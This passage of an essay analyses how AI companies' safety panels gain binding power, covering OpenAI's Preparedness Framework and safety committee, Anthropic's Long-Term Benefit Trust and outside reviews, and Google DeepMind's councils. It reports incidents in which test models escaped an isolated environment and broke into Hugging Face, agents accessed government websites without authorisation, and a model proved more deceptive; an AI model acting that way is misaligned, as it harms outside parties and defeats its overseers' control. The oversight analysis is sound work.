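The third route is a contract, such as the one between Meta and its Oversight Board. In February 2024 a Delaware trial judge struck down many of the approval rights that the investment bank Moelis had promised its founder by contract, because they left the directors too little to decide. Within months the state legislature changed the law, and a company may now promise a stockholder that it will not take specified actions without the consent of named people or bodies, who need not be directors. A safety panel could be one of those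 bodies.

If a company breaks such a contract, a Delaware court can order it to keep its promise when money would not make up for the breach, so the company may face more than the damages that Schuett and colleagues describe. But someone with the right to sue has to ask the court for that order before the release, so the contract should require the company to give advance notice of each release and to pay the panel's legal costs.

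| Route | If the company ignores the panel | Who can end the panel's power |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | No legal consequence in most cases | The directors |
| Charter term | A court can block the act or declare it void | The directors and stockholders together |
| Special shares | A court can enforce the rights attached to them | The directors and stockholders, normally with the consent of the special shares' holders |
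| Contract | Damages, or an order to comply | The parties by agreement, or the company alone once the contract expires |

Special shares are usually the hardest of these to remove, because Delaware law gives their holders a separate vote on charter amendments that would harm their rights. That vote does not automatically apply if the company makes the same change through a merger, even one with an empty shell it set up for the purpose. Lawyers can close this well-known gap by writing the terms of the shares so that the vote also covers mergers.

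### What reversal leaves of binding power

Someone can undo the work of each of these lawful panels. A Japanese judge can acquit a person a commission sends to trial, the US health secretary can block a task force recommendation, and stockholders can rewrite a charter. The panels' verdicts still bind those they apply to. Insurers, for example, must cover a recommended service even if they disagree with the task force, and only the secretary can release them.

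Binding power also changes what happens when nobody acts. Suppose a panel makes 20 recommendations, and the official above it dislikes 6 of them but is willing to block only 2 publicly. If the panel can only advise, she adopts the 14 she likes. If its recommendations take effect unless she blocks them, 18 take effect. The panel gains the 4 she dislikes but won't block, but it still loses the 2 she opposes most, which may be the most important.

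How much this protects an AI safety panel's power depends on who can reverse it. Directors chosen by the chief executive may quickly lift a veto for her, while directors who answer to other people may refuse. Even a charter term gives little protection if one founder controls most of the votes, because Delaware normally lets stockholders approve an amendment in writing, without a meeting. With friendly directors, such a founder could remove the panel's power one day and release the model the next. A charter could require sixty days' public notice before any amendment that weakened the panel. The founder could still make the change, but employees, customers and regulators would have time to object before the release.

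## OpenAI's safety advisers and the committee that can stop a release

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of company leaders and mostly makes recommendations about new models. The Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, and its members are directors of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. A public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a public purpose, runs the business, and the nonprofit can appoint and remove the corporation's directors.

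### From test results to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company decides whether a model is safe enough to release. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three abilities that could lead to such harm: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. Each ability has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

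Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that is unusually good at hacking. Staff run automated tests on a version that rarely refuses requests, to see how much a determined attacker could get out of it. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. The group can ask for a deeper study, for example by outside experts, before it decides whether the model has crossed a threshold.

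If the model has reached High, staff write a second report on safeguards. It covers the ways the model could cause severe harm, how well OpenAI can prevent each one, and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or call for stronger ones.

The recommendation goes to Sam Altman, the chief executive, or to someone he designates. That person makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. The Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it or order a different course.

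The group's advice is close to the weakest kind, which a decision-maker may ignore without telling anyone. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish its test results and its reasons for going ahead, but not what the group recommended, so outsiders cannot calculate how often its decisions match the group's advice. Employees can ask for a summary of the recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information, so Altman would find it hard to hide an override from staff.

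Altman or his delegate also appoints the group's members and its chair. Members serve for one year, and the chair makes any final decision the group needs. A chief executive who disliked the group's advice could therefore replace all of its members within a year, or just appoint a different chair.

The framework also lets the chief executive decide without the group's participation, so that the group cannot "filibuster", a US Senate term for blocking a vote by prolonging debate. A deadline would also prevent a slow group from delaying a release. Under the present rule, Altman could release a model before the group met and still comply with the framework's rules on who decides.

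The group does make the final decision on whether the framework covers a model when the answer is unclear. This partly protects it from the kind of decline in referrals that the FDA's committees suffered. But OpenAI also asks the group to make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". Members who take this seriously may ask for a small change where they would have preferred a long delay, and Altman will then have fewer reasons to override them.

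### A separate council on well-being

The framework covers only severe harm, so it leaves out most of the ways a chatbot could affect its users' mental health. In October 2025 OpenAI set up an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, with eight outside specialists. The company said it would remain responsible for its decisions, so the council can only advise.

On the day OpenAI announced the council, Altman said that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. As with Axon's drones, announcing the plan so early made it more embarrassing to drop. OpenAI missed the December date and postponed the launch again in early 2026. The council may have contributed to the delay, but OpenAI also needed a reliable way to tell adults from children, so the delay alone is weak evidence that OpenAI followed the council's advice.

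### The promised rewrite

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that none of its models had reached the framework's Critical level, and that it expected to update the framework before one did. On 18 August 2026 it announced a rewrite, after finding that its upcoming model Astra might already have reached Critical for hacking. Most of the existing framework dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.

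OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, that it was still working on a framework for its newer practices. Its list of recent safety posts, *Safety*, shows no replacement for the April 2025 version up to 9 November, so that version seems to be the latest one in force.

In the meantime, OpenAI has begun requiring automated detectors to run whenever its more capable models use tools during training or evaluation, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The detectors add roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity they cover. If they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

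Under this rule, work stops if nobody can give a clear answer in time, whereas at OpenAI, Altman may go ahead when the Safety Advisory Group hasn't answered. None of the changes the company announced in August gives the group more power over a release.

The group's role also has less legal backing than some of OpenAI's other commitments. In May 2026 the company published a shorter document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with European law and California's AI safety law, SB 53. Breaking it can bring penalties in California. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that criticised OpenAI's restructuring, points out that this document does not make the Safety Advisory Group responsible for judging thresholds and safeguards. OpenAI's answer in the framework is, in effect, that the two documents together describe its practices, and that the older one covers those that go beyond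 the law. That division is reasonable, but it means OpenAI probably risks less legally by weakening the group than by breaking the newer document.

### How the committee gained a veto

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Altman was a member, and the committee could only make recommendations to the full board. In September 2024 he left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The board also gave the committee authority to delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns. At that stage the directors could have revoked this authority, because it rested on a board decision.

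OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring strengthened the committee's position. OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, and California's attorney general, who supervises charitable assets in the state, could have objected. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records what OpenAI promised in return for his not objecting. Delaware's attorney general obtained similar commitments.

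Under the California agreement, the nonprofit and the company must sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. If an action needs the committee's approval, the company has to wait for an answer. But OpenAI has not published the contract, so outsiders don't know which actions need approval or whether silence counts as approval after a certain time.

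The committee can also require safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Suppose a new model often deceives its users but scores below High on every test, the Safety Advisory Group recommends release, and Altman agrees. The committee could still stop the release because of the deception, even though the framework sets no threshold for it.

The framework lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards when a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk and say publicly that it is making it, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's. The committee could refuse to approve a release with reduced safeguards even if OpenAI met all these conditions.

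When directors of either body decide questions of safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity, not stockholders' financial interests. In the earlier example of a chief executive who would gain $10 million by ignoring her panel, this rule would bar the directors from considering the $10 million. The rule may be less strict in practice, because a director can sincerely believe that the mission needs the money.

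### Who can enforce the agreement

If the company released a model without the committee's approval, the nonprofit could sue it under their contract. The attorney general could also take a dispute over the agreement to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Only he and the nonprofit are parties to the agreement, so OpenAI's employees and users have no clear right to enforce it. Neither party can end it without the other's written consent.

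The nonprofit must tell the attorney general in advance about any material change to the committee's authority, though it does not need his permission. It has also promised that the committee "will continue to have" the power to halt releases, so if it removed that power, he could argue that it had broken the agreement. The committee is better protected than it was under the board's 2024 decision.

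It is much harder for the attorney general to notice that a committee has stopped using its powers, because OpenAI does not have to send him the committee's verdicts or publish them. Senior company staff must be available to meet his office every quarter, and members of one of the nonprofit's committees must be available twice a year. His staff can ask about particular releases at these meetings if they know what to ask.

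The agreement also leaves open whether the nonprofit's full board can reverse the committee. Boards usually control their own committees. If this one does, it could lift the committee's veto on a release by the company, and almost all of the board's members are also directors of that company.

### Two requests for delay

Kolter testified about the committee's record in May 2026, in Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, which Musk later lost. According to the transcript that Not For Private Gain cites, he recalled "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that the committee's requests for more information had delayed a model on many other occasions. He said nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

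This is the best public evidence that the committee has affected releases, and it suggests that the power to delay them has worked at least twice. Informal delays may matter as much as formal ones. If the company needs approval to release a model, it has to wait while the committee reads another set of test results, even if nobody has voted against the release.

The quoted testimony doesn't name the two models or say why or for how long they were delayed. Outsiders also don't know how many releases the committee reviewed. Two formal requests for delay would be 5% of 40 reviews but 20% of 10. OpenAI had an interest in persuading the court that its nonprofit was in control.

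The lack of pushback may mean that managers accepted the committee's final say, or that they agreed the models needed more work. In the second case, advice would have been enough. A delay that Altman opposed and that cost OpenAI a great deal of money would be a stronger test of the committee's power. Nothing in Kolter's evidence suggests that this has happened.

### The Hugging Face incident

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The incident happened during evaluations, so it involved no decision to release a model.

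Staff had several chances to stop the tests or refer the problem to someone more senior. According to Not For Private Gain, on 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping the tests "was not required". On 4 July AI agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. After the agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

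One of OpenAI's main monitoring systems was not running on these tests because the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The same mistake can keep the Safety Advisory Group from catching a danger. Under the framework, OpenAI reviews a model during development if it forecasts that the model could pose a severe risk before release. If the forecast is too low, nobody refers the model to the group, and the group loses its chance to advise even though nobody meant to avoid it.

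The Safety and Security Committee oversees development as well as release, so its formal authority covered these tests. But OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes. Kolter has a right to the information that OpenAI's board regularly receives, and to anything else it receives on AI safety and security. That right would not have helped him if staff thought an incident too minor to report to the board.

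OpenAI says the committee is overseeing its investigation of the incident. The company could also report every escape from a test environment to the committee within a day, whether or not staff think it is serious. The committee would receive some trivial reports, but it would no longer depend on the judgment of people who may have underestimated the model.

### Who slowed Astra

OpenAI's next decisions were more cautious. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, as its framework required.

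By 18 August OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. This was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of AI development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The large run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra*, and it later released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

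In late September OpenAI again paused the training of its most advanced models after finding more cases in which AI agents exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. Then, on 28 September, it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). NPR called the decision a delay, while Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, wrote that OpenAI would not release the model.

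The table compares these decisions with the two delays Kolter described.

| What OpenAI held back | When | Who is known to have decided |
|---|---|---|
| Two models that Kolter did not name | By May 2026 | The Safety and Security Committee formally requested the delays |
| Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements | August 2026 | Unknown |
| Two weeks of reinforcement learning, and the largest planned run | August 2026 | Unknown |
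| Training of the most advanced models | September 2026 | Unknown |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | September 2026 | Unknown, though the head of safety systems explained the decision |

A written rule may have contributed more to the August slowdown than either panel did. Under the framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. Such a rule can constrain a company without a panel's verdict, because the company has said in advance what it will do and outsiders can check whether it did. But someone still has to interpret the rule. OpenAI continued the Astra work that met its new security requirements and paused the rest. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI was improvising those requirements and should have published them before any model reached Critical.

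If OpenAI followed its own procedure, the Safety Advisory Group judged the new safeguards and Altman or his delegate accepted them. The committee may have had to approve them too. OpenAI's announcement of 18 August refers only to what "we" decided, so readers can't tell whether the advisers wanted a longer pause or Altman wanted a shorter one.

The GPT-6.1 Astra decision is somewhat better evidence that safety concerns can change a release. Before its researchers raised concerns, OpenAI had planned to release the model in October. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the model scored poorly on alignment tests, which measure whether it behaves as intended, and was more prone to deception than earlier models. The Safety and Security Committee's power to halt a model that passes the risk thresholds is well suited to this kind of problem. But OpenAI was under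 public pressure after a summer of incidents, and Altman had been calling for the whole industry to slow down, so he may have needed no persuading and the committee may have played no part in the decision.

Jackson gives OpenAI credit for holding the model back, but argues that a private company should not decide whether to release a potentially dangerous product. OpenAI's committee doesn't fully answer this objection, because although its members owe their duties to the nonprofit's mission, they are still directors of an organisation that owns a large stake in the company.

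### The people who prepare the evidence

Both panels rely on employees to test models and report the results. OpenAI's preparedness team did much of this work for the gravest risks. The Financial Times reported that the company disbanded the team at the end of July 2026, which OpenAI denied. Its spokesperson told The Next Web that the company had research leaders for hacking, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026).

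According to both accounts, OpenAI divided the work by subject among senior staff in existing teams. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led preparedness since February, moved to a narrower job studying AI systems that improve themselves. The previous head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left the company in July.

Splitting up the work could improve it. The Next Web notes that colleagues can file warnings with a central risk team and then forget them, while specialists who work beside the engineers may notice problems sooner. But those specialists may find it harder to criticise the people they work with every day. A separate team can also compare risks across subjects, and outsiders know whom to ask about its conclusions. A panel would be less exposed to these problems if it had a few analysts of its own to rerun a sample of the tests.

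### How independent the committee is

The critics mainly worry that the committee has strong powers but little capacity to use them. Its members are part-time directors. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them oversee the company, though it had hired people to make grants and run its general operations. If members depend on managers for both the test results and their interpretation, they may approve releases they would have stopped with better information.

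The nonprofit's directors could give the committee its own technical staff. Under the California agreement, the company must provide the staff, technology and research access that the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit board's view prevails. The directors' apparent failure to give the committee technical staff is more worrying because they have this power.

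In September 2026, every member of the OpenAI nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Two directors who joined both boards in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. OpenAI had until late October to ensure that at least one more director served only on the nonprofit's board, but it had not named one by September.

Overlapping boards help directors learn more about the company's plans, and directors who sit on both must take annual training on their separate duties. But a director who has just approved a budget that depends on an autumn release may find it hard, an hour later and in another role, to vote to delay that release. Adding one more independent director would help only a little if the rest still controlled who served on the committee.

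Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the nonprofit differently when he testified in Musk's suit. When asked whether it employed AI safety researchers, he said that the public benefit corporation "does AI research and ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The critics think he overlooked the committee's role, but the question was about research staff, so he may only have meant that the nonprofit does no research of its own. Even so, a committee that can stop the company needs enough expertise to know when the company's researchers are wrong.

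In their review of the restructuring agreements, the critics rate OpenAI compliant on the committee's power to halt releases, because of Kolter's testimony. They presume it has complied on the approval right, since they have not seen the contract. They rate it potentially noncompliant on giving the nonprofit enough resources and on considering only the mission in safety decisions. Their evidence on safety decisions is mostly the company's recent incidents, which could also have resulted from carelessness.

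OpenAI could answer many of these questions without revealing how its models work or publishing dangerous technical details. The company must publish a report on its mission at least once a year, and the critics want the first one to define "safety and security" decisions and describe each time the committee required a safeguard or delayed a model. A fuller report would also list every major release, with what the Safety Advisory Group recommended, what Altman or his delegate decided, and when the committee gave its approval. Readers could then see how often the decision went against the group's advice.

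## Trustees and outside reviewers at Anthropic and other AI companies

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release itself. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the chief executive and one other officer make most release decisions. Two groups of outsiders provide a check on these officers. The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect most of the company's directors, and independent organisations can review its safety reports.

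### The two people who decide

Anthropic publishes a risk report on its models every three to six months. Under version 3.4 of its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the report must describe the catastrophic harm the models could cause and the safeguards against it. It must also explain whether the benefits of going ahead justify the remaining risk.

Staff experts write the report, and colleagues look for weak arguments and missing evidence. The report and the criticism then go to Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will develop or release. The policy has no rule for a disagreement between them. After approving the report, they send it to the board and the trust with their decisions and the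 internal criticism.

The directors and trustees therefore learn of most decisions after Amodei and the officer have made them. Receiving the internal criticism itself, rather than a summary, helps them see which objections the two rejected.

The procedure changes when competitors' actions play "a major role" in Anthropic's decision to proceed. Both the board and the trust must then approve the risk report, so either can veto it. For example, staff might put the chance that a new model contributes to a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000, which they consider too high. Anthropic might still decide to release it because rivals already sell similar models and withholding it would lower the total risk by only 1 in 10,000.

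Extra scrutiny makes sense here because every company can use the same argument. If four companies sell equally dangerous models, each can point to the other three and conclude that its own adds little danger. But the policy doesn't name anyone to decide when the argument plays a major role, and the Responsible Scaling Officer decides how to interpret the policy. A report that mentioned competitors only in passing would avoid the veto, although the trustees would see it afterwards and could object.

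These judgments have mattered more since Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to keeping the risks from its own models acceptable, whatever other developers did. Anthropic dropped that commitment because it thought the world could become less safe if careful companies paused while careless ones continued. It still promises to delay a very capable model in some situations, for example if it cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained and has, by its own judgment, a clear lead over every competitor.

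The trust's part varies with the decision.

| Decision | Who makes it | The trust's part |
|---|---|---|
| Approving an ordinary risk report | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Hears afterwards |
| Approving a report that relies heavily on competitors' risks | The board and the trust | Must approve |
| Choosing an outside reviewer | Anthropic, after consulting the board | Must approve |
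| Holding a review that the policy does not otherwise require | The trust, by asking for one | Decides |
| Changing the policy | The board | Gives its views |
| Electing most of the directors | The trust | Decides |

The board can amend the policy after consulting the trustees, even if they object. This power, in the fifth row, weakens the provisions in the four rows above it. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026. The trust's power to elect directors is more secure because it comes from a special share.

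### From the trust to a release

According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for a planned public offering, the trust's Class T stock carries no right to profits but generally lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the directors.

The trust has five seats. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) listed four trustees in late October. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. According to the company's July announcement of Bernanke's appointment (Anthropic, 2026), trustees own no Anthropic shares. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so Amodei can't replace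 them the way Altman can replace OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group.

*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, described the seven-seat board as it stood in early October. Ordinary shareholders had elected Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, and investors with preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The trust's fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

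The trust's side could outvote the other three directors when it had four. With only three, a vote that split along those lines would be tied, and the chief executive could break the tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The trustees could have restored their majority by naming one more director, but they left the seat empty for about five months, which suggests they did not expect a serious dispute with management.

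Suppose the trustees heard on Monday that Amodei planned to release a model on Friday, and they thought the model was dangerous. They could ask the directors they had elected to call a vote, but those directors make up their own minds. If the directors refused, the trustees could replace them, and the new directors would have to understand the problem and then instruct or dismiss Amodei. All of this would have to happen in four days. The trust's power is better suited to a long disagreement, in which a chief executive knows he will need the directors' support again next year.

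Anthropic must regularly brief the trustees on its risk reports. According to loops, the company's charter also requires it to give them advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the registration statement denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy.

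*Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in the Swiss business magazine Bilanz, says the trust can stop company decisions. Under the July policy, the trust can directly stop only risk reports that rely heavily on competitors. For most other decisions, the trustees would have to work through the board.

In October, the members of the board's safety and risk committee were Narasimhan and Liddell, according to the Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* Since both hold seats that the trust fills, the committee could give the trustees a closer view of particular releases. As a side effect, the trust's control makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from having an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee.

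### Is the trust powerless?

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), which lawyers wrote for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that a supermajority of stockholders could amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent. It calls this power "a kind of failsafe" that protected stockholders from the trustees. The required supermajority was to grow over time, as the technology became more powerful and the company's commitment more important.

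A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, drew attention to the provision that lets stockholders rewrite the trust. If those stockholders are willing to side with management, the trustees can elect a majority of the board only as long as they don't use that power in ways the stockholders dislike. Outsiders could not check how likely this was because Anthropic had not published the trust agreement. It was still unpublished in early October 2026, according to loops, who found nothing in the company's charter that let stockholders override the trust and inferred that any such mechanism must be in the agreement.

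Some of the original doubts have faded. When the post appeared, the trust did not yet have the right to elect a majority. By October 2026 it held four of the seven seats and had filled three of them with well-known people who have careers outside Anthropic. These appointments show that the trust has at least some power.

The planned share sale raises a different worry, because just before it Anthropic will issue a single Class F share to a company owned by its seven co-founders. That share will carry 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of directors the trust doesn't choose. Public investors will share the other 49.9%, however much stock they buy. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, the Class F votes will be split in the same proportions as the public's. The share will disappear once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

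Employees other than the founders will receive Class E shares, which vote only on certain limited matters. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The lawyers presented this failsafe in 2023 as a protection for stockholders, who might fear that the trustees would neglect profits. If that conclusion is right, the people now best placed to use the failsafe would be the managers whom the trust is supposed to oversee and the staff who work for them.

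Employees might refuse to help the founders, particularly if the dispute concerned safety, but they can also side with a popular chief executive. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, most of the company's employees threatened to leave unless he returned. A trustee who remembers that may hesitate to start a similar dispute.

The trust is therefore not powerless, but it is weakest in a dispute with founders who have their staff behind them, which is when a safety body most needs strength. It has more power when the founders disagree among themselves or would be embarrassed by an open campaign against the trustees. It also stands to gain power as founders leave, and Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic once enough of them have gone.

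He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. None of the four trustees built a career in AI research, although Stubbs and Fontaine know a good deal about national security. A trustee without technical training can still ask why staff objected to a release, but will struggle to tell whether the answer is right. The trust's newer powers could help, because they let the trustees call in someone able to judge the answer.

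### How an outside review works

On 29 April 2026, Anthropic gave the trustees the right to request an outside review of a risk report, to approve or reject the choice of reviewers, and to receive regular briefings, according to the company's public log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic says it is working toward regular outside review of its risk reports, but its policy requires a review only if the trust requests one or if a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". The trust can request a review of all or part of a report, and can have it done in public or in private. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research. A report is significantly redacted if a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether its conclusions are right. The chief executive,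 the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the trust can each declare a report significantly redacted, so the chief executive cannot prevent the trustees from doing so.

Anthropic then proposes a reviewer, who must know how to test for dangerous abilities and have reasons to be candid. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the work and their superiors must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Those people and their superiors also must not have family or romantic ties to anyone at the company. Anthropic also rules out teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on AI companies continuing to work with them. An organisation that earned half its income from working with AI companies might still qualify, and the trustees would have to decide whether that was too much.

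The reviewer receives the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it. Anthropic may omit from this version only what it must withhold by law or to protect its legal rights, and it expects such omissions to be uncommon. It can divide the report among several reviewers, provided each section goes to at least one of them. This lets specialists judge the parts they know best, but nobody outside the company might see how the parts fit together. For instance, reviewers could miss that one section relies on a safeguard that another section shows to be weak.

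Anthropic asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days. The review should cover whether the report has enough information, how sound its reasoning is, which claims the reviewer disputes and how the company could reduce the risk. The reviewer also judges the redactions without revealing what they hide, and says whether any of the hidden material bears on a disagreement, which is valuable to outsiders who cannot see that material.

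The reviewer must keep confidential information secret but is otherwise free to publish, including complaints about how Anthropic behaved during the review. The company therefore has no general right to suppress an unfavourable conclusion, though it has some control over the supporting evidence a reviewer can publish.

Amodei and the officer have usually made their decision by the time anyone outside reads the review. A reviewer who received the report a week after the trustees and took the full 30 days would publish 37 days after the trustees saw it. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report, and may later require this.

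The delay can be much longer for a new model, because Anthropic does not publish a risk report with every release. Suppose it released a model a week after one report and published its next report six months after the first. The outside review of the second report could appear about seven months after the model's release. If the new model were significantly more capable, Anthropic would have to publish its own risk analysis at the time of release, but outside review is compulsory only for the regular reports.

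The procedure does not require Anthropic to respond to the reviewer. A review is therefore the weakest kind of verdict, advice the company can ignore, even when the policy requires the company to commission it. Anthropic could accept a duty to respond, as Meta does, and list in each risk report what it had done about the previous reviewer's recommendations.

Employees provide another check on redactions. Until July 2026, the policy entitled all staff with ordinary security clearance to read the full risk report. Version 3.4 guarantees the full text to at least 200 employees and gives the rest a version with minimal redactions, because Anthropic thought some material was too sensitive to share across a growing company. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public.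 It would still be hard to keep 200 readers quiet about a misleading report, but Anthropic can choose who they are.

Anthropic also commissions an outside check, roughly once a year, on whether it has followed the policy's procedures. The company's own review in 2024 shows why an outsider is useful. It found that one round of safety tests had finished three days late, under a rule that required them every three months. Anthropic disclosed the lapse and extended the interval to six months, saying that rushing made the tests worse. That may well be true, but a company that finds its own breach and then rewrites the rule does not have to persuade anyone else. The newer check covers only procedure, so the reviewers will not judge whether Anthropic's decisions were safe.

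### What outside criticism changed

Anthropic has sometimes changed its policy after criticism from people with no authority over the company. After it published a rewritten version of the policy in February 2026, readers pointed out two unclear passages, and Anthropic revised both in April.

One of these passages set the threshold for automating AI research. It described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This could mean that AI capabilities were advancing twice as fast, or that researchers were twice as productive. Anthropic chose the first meaning, which is probably harder to satisfy, since doubling researchers' output doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress. In the other passage, Anthropic made clear that it could pause development whenever it thought this was appropriate.

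Anthropic said that neither revision significantly changed the policy's substance. The critics got a clearer rule, which will make it easier to tell later whether Anthropic has broken it, but no new safeguard or delay. Complying required the company to give up almost nothing, as when Meta restores a post.

Anthropic revised the threshold again in July. One way to cross it now is for Anthropic to observe or expect AI capabilities improving at twice their earlier rate. It must also be plausible that automated research is a substantial cause and that the trend will lead to further acceleration. Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools greatly helped researchers but the overall pace of progress stayed the same because other sources of progress were slowing down.

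### When a forecast crosses the threshold

Under this wording, Anthropic could announce that it had crossed the threshold because of progress it expects from future models, even if its current models had not yet doubled the rate of progress. That announcement alone would not make an outside review compulsory, because the rule applies to risk reports. The next report might be up to six months away, and it would require a review only if it covered a highly capable model and was significantly redacted.

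Anthropic could dispute whether the report covered such a model. Under the policy, a model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that "it crosses the threshold", and the forecast would concern models that did not yet exist. Anthropic could argue that the company had crossed the threshold but no model in the report had. This reading would be strained, because the policy lists outside review among the company's plans for AI at this level. The trustees could settle the matter without interpreting the policy, because they may ask for a review of any risk report.

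The first condition is less certain. Under the policy, a model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that "it crosses the threshold", but the November statement relied on models that did not yet exist. Anthropic could argue that no model in the next report has crossed the threshold, even though the company has. That reading would be strained, because the policy lists outside review among the company's plans for AI at this level. The trustees can settle the matter without interpreting the policy, since they may ask for a review of any risk report. Whether they do so will be a fair indication of how they intend to use their powers.

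### Google DeepMind and joint reviews

At Google DeepMind, internal councils have the role that two officers have at Anthropic. The September 2025 version of the company's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without better safeguards. When a model reaches one, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. Google makes the model generally available only after the appropriate internal governance body finds the case adequate. The February 2025 version listed Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council as one example of such a body.

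On paper, the Google council's verdict is stronger than advice, because the release has to wait for its approval. But the council is part of the company whose product it judges, and Google can change its members or instructions. Outsiders also cannot easily tell which body ruled on a given model. Anthropic gives less power to an internal committee but publicly names the two people who are responsible.

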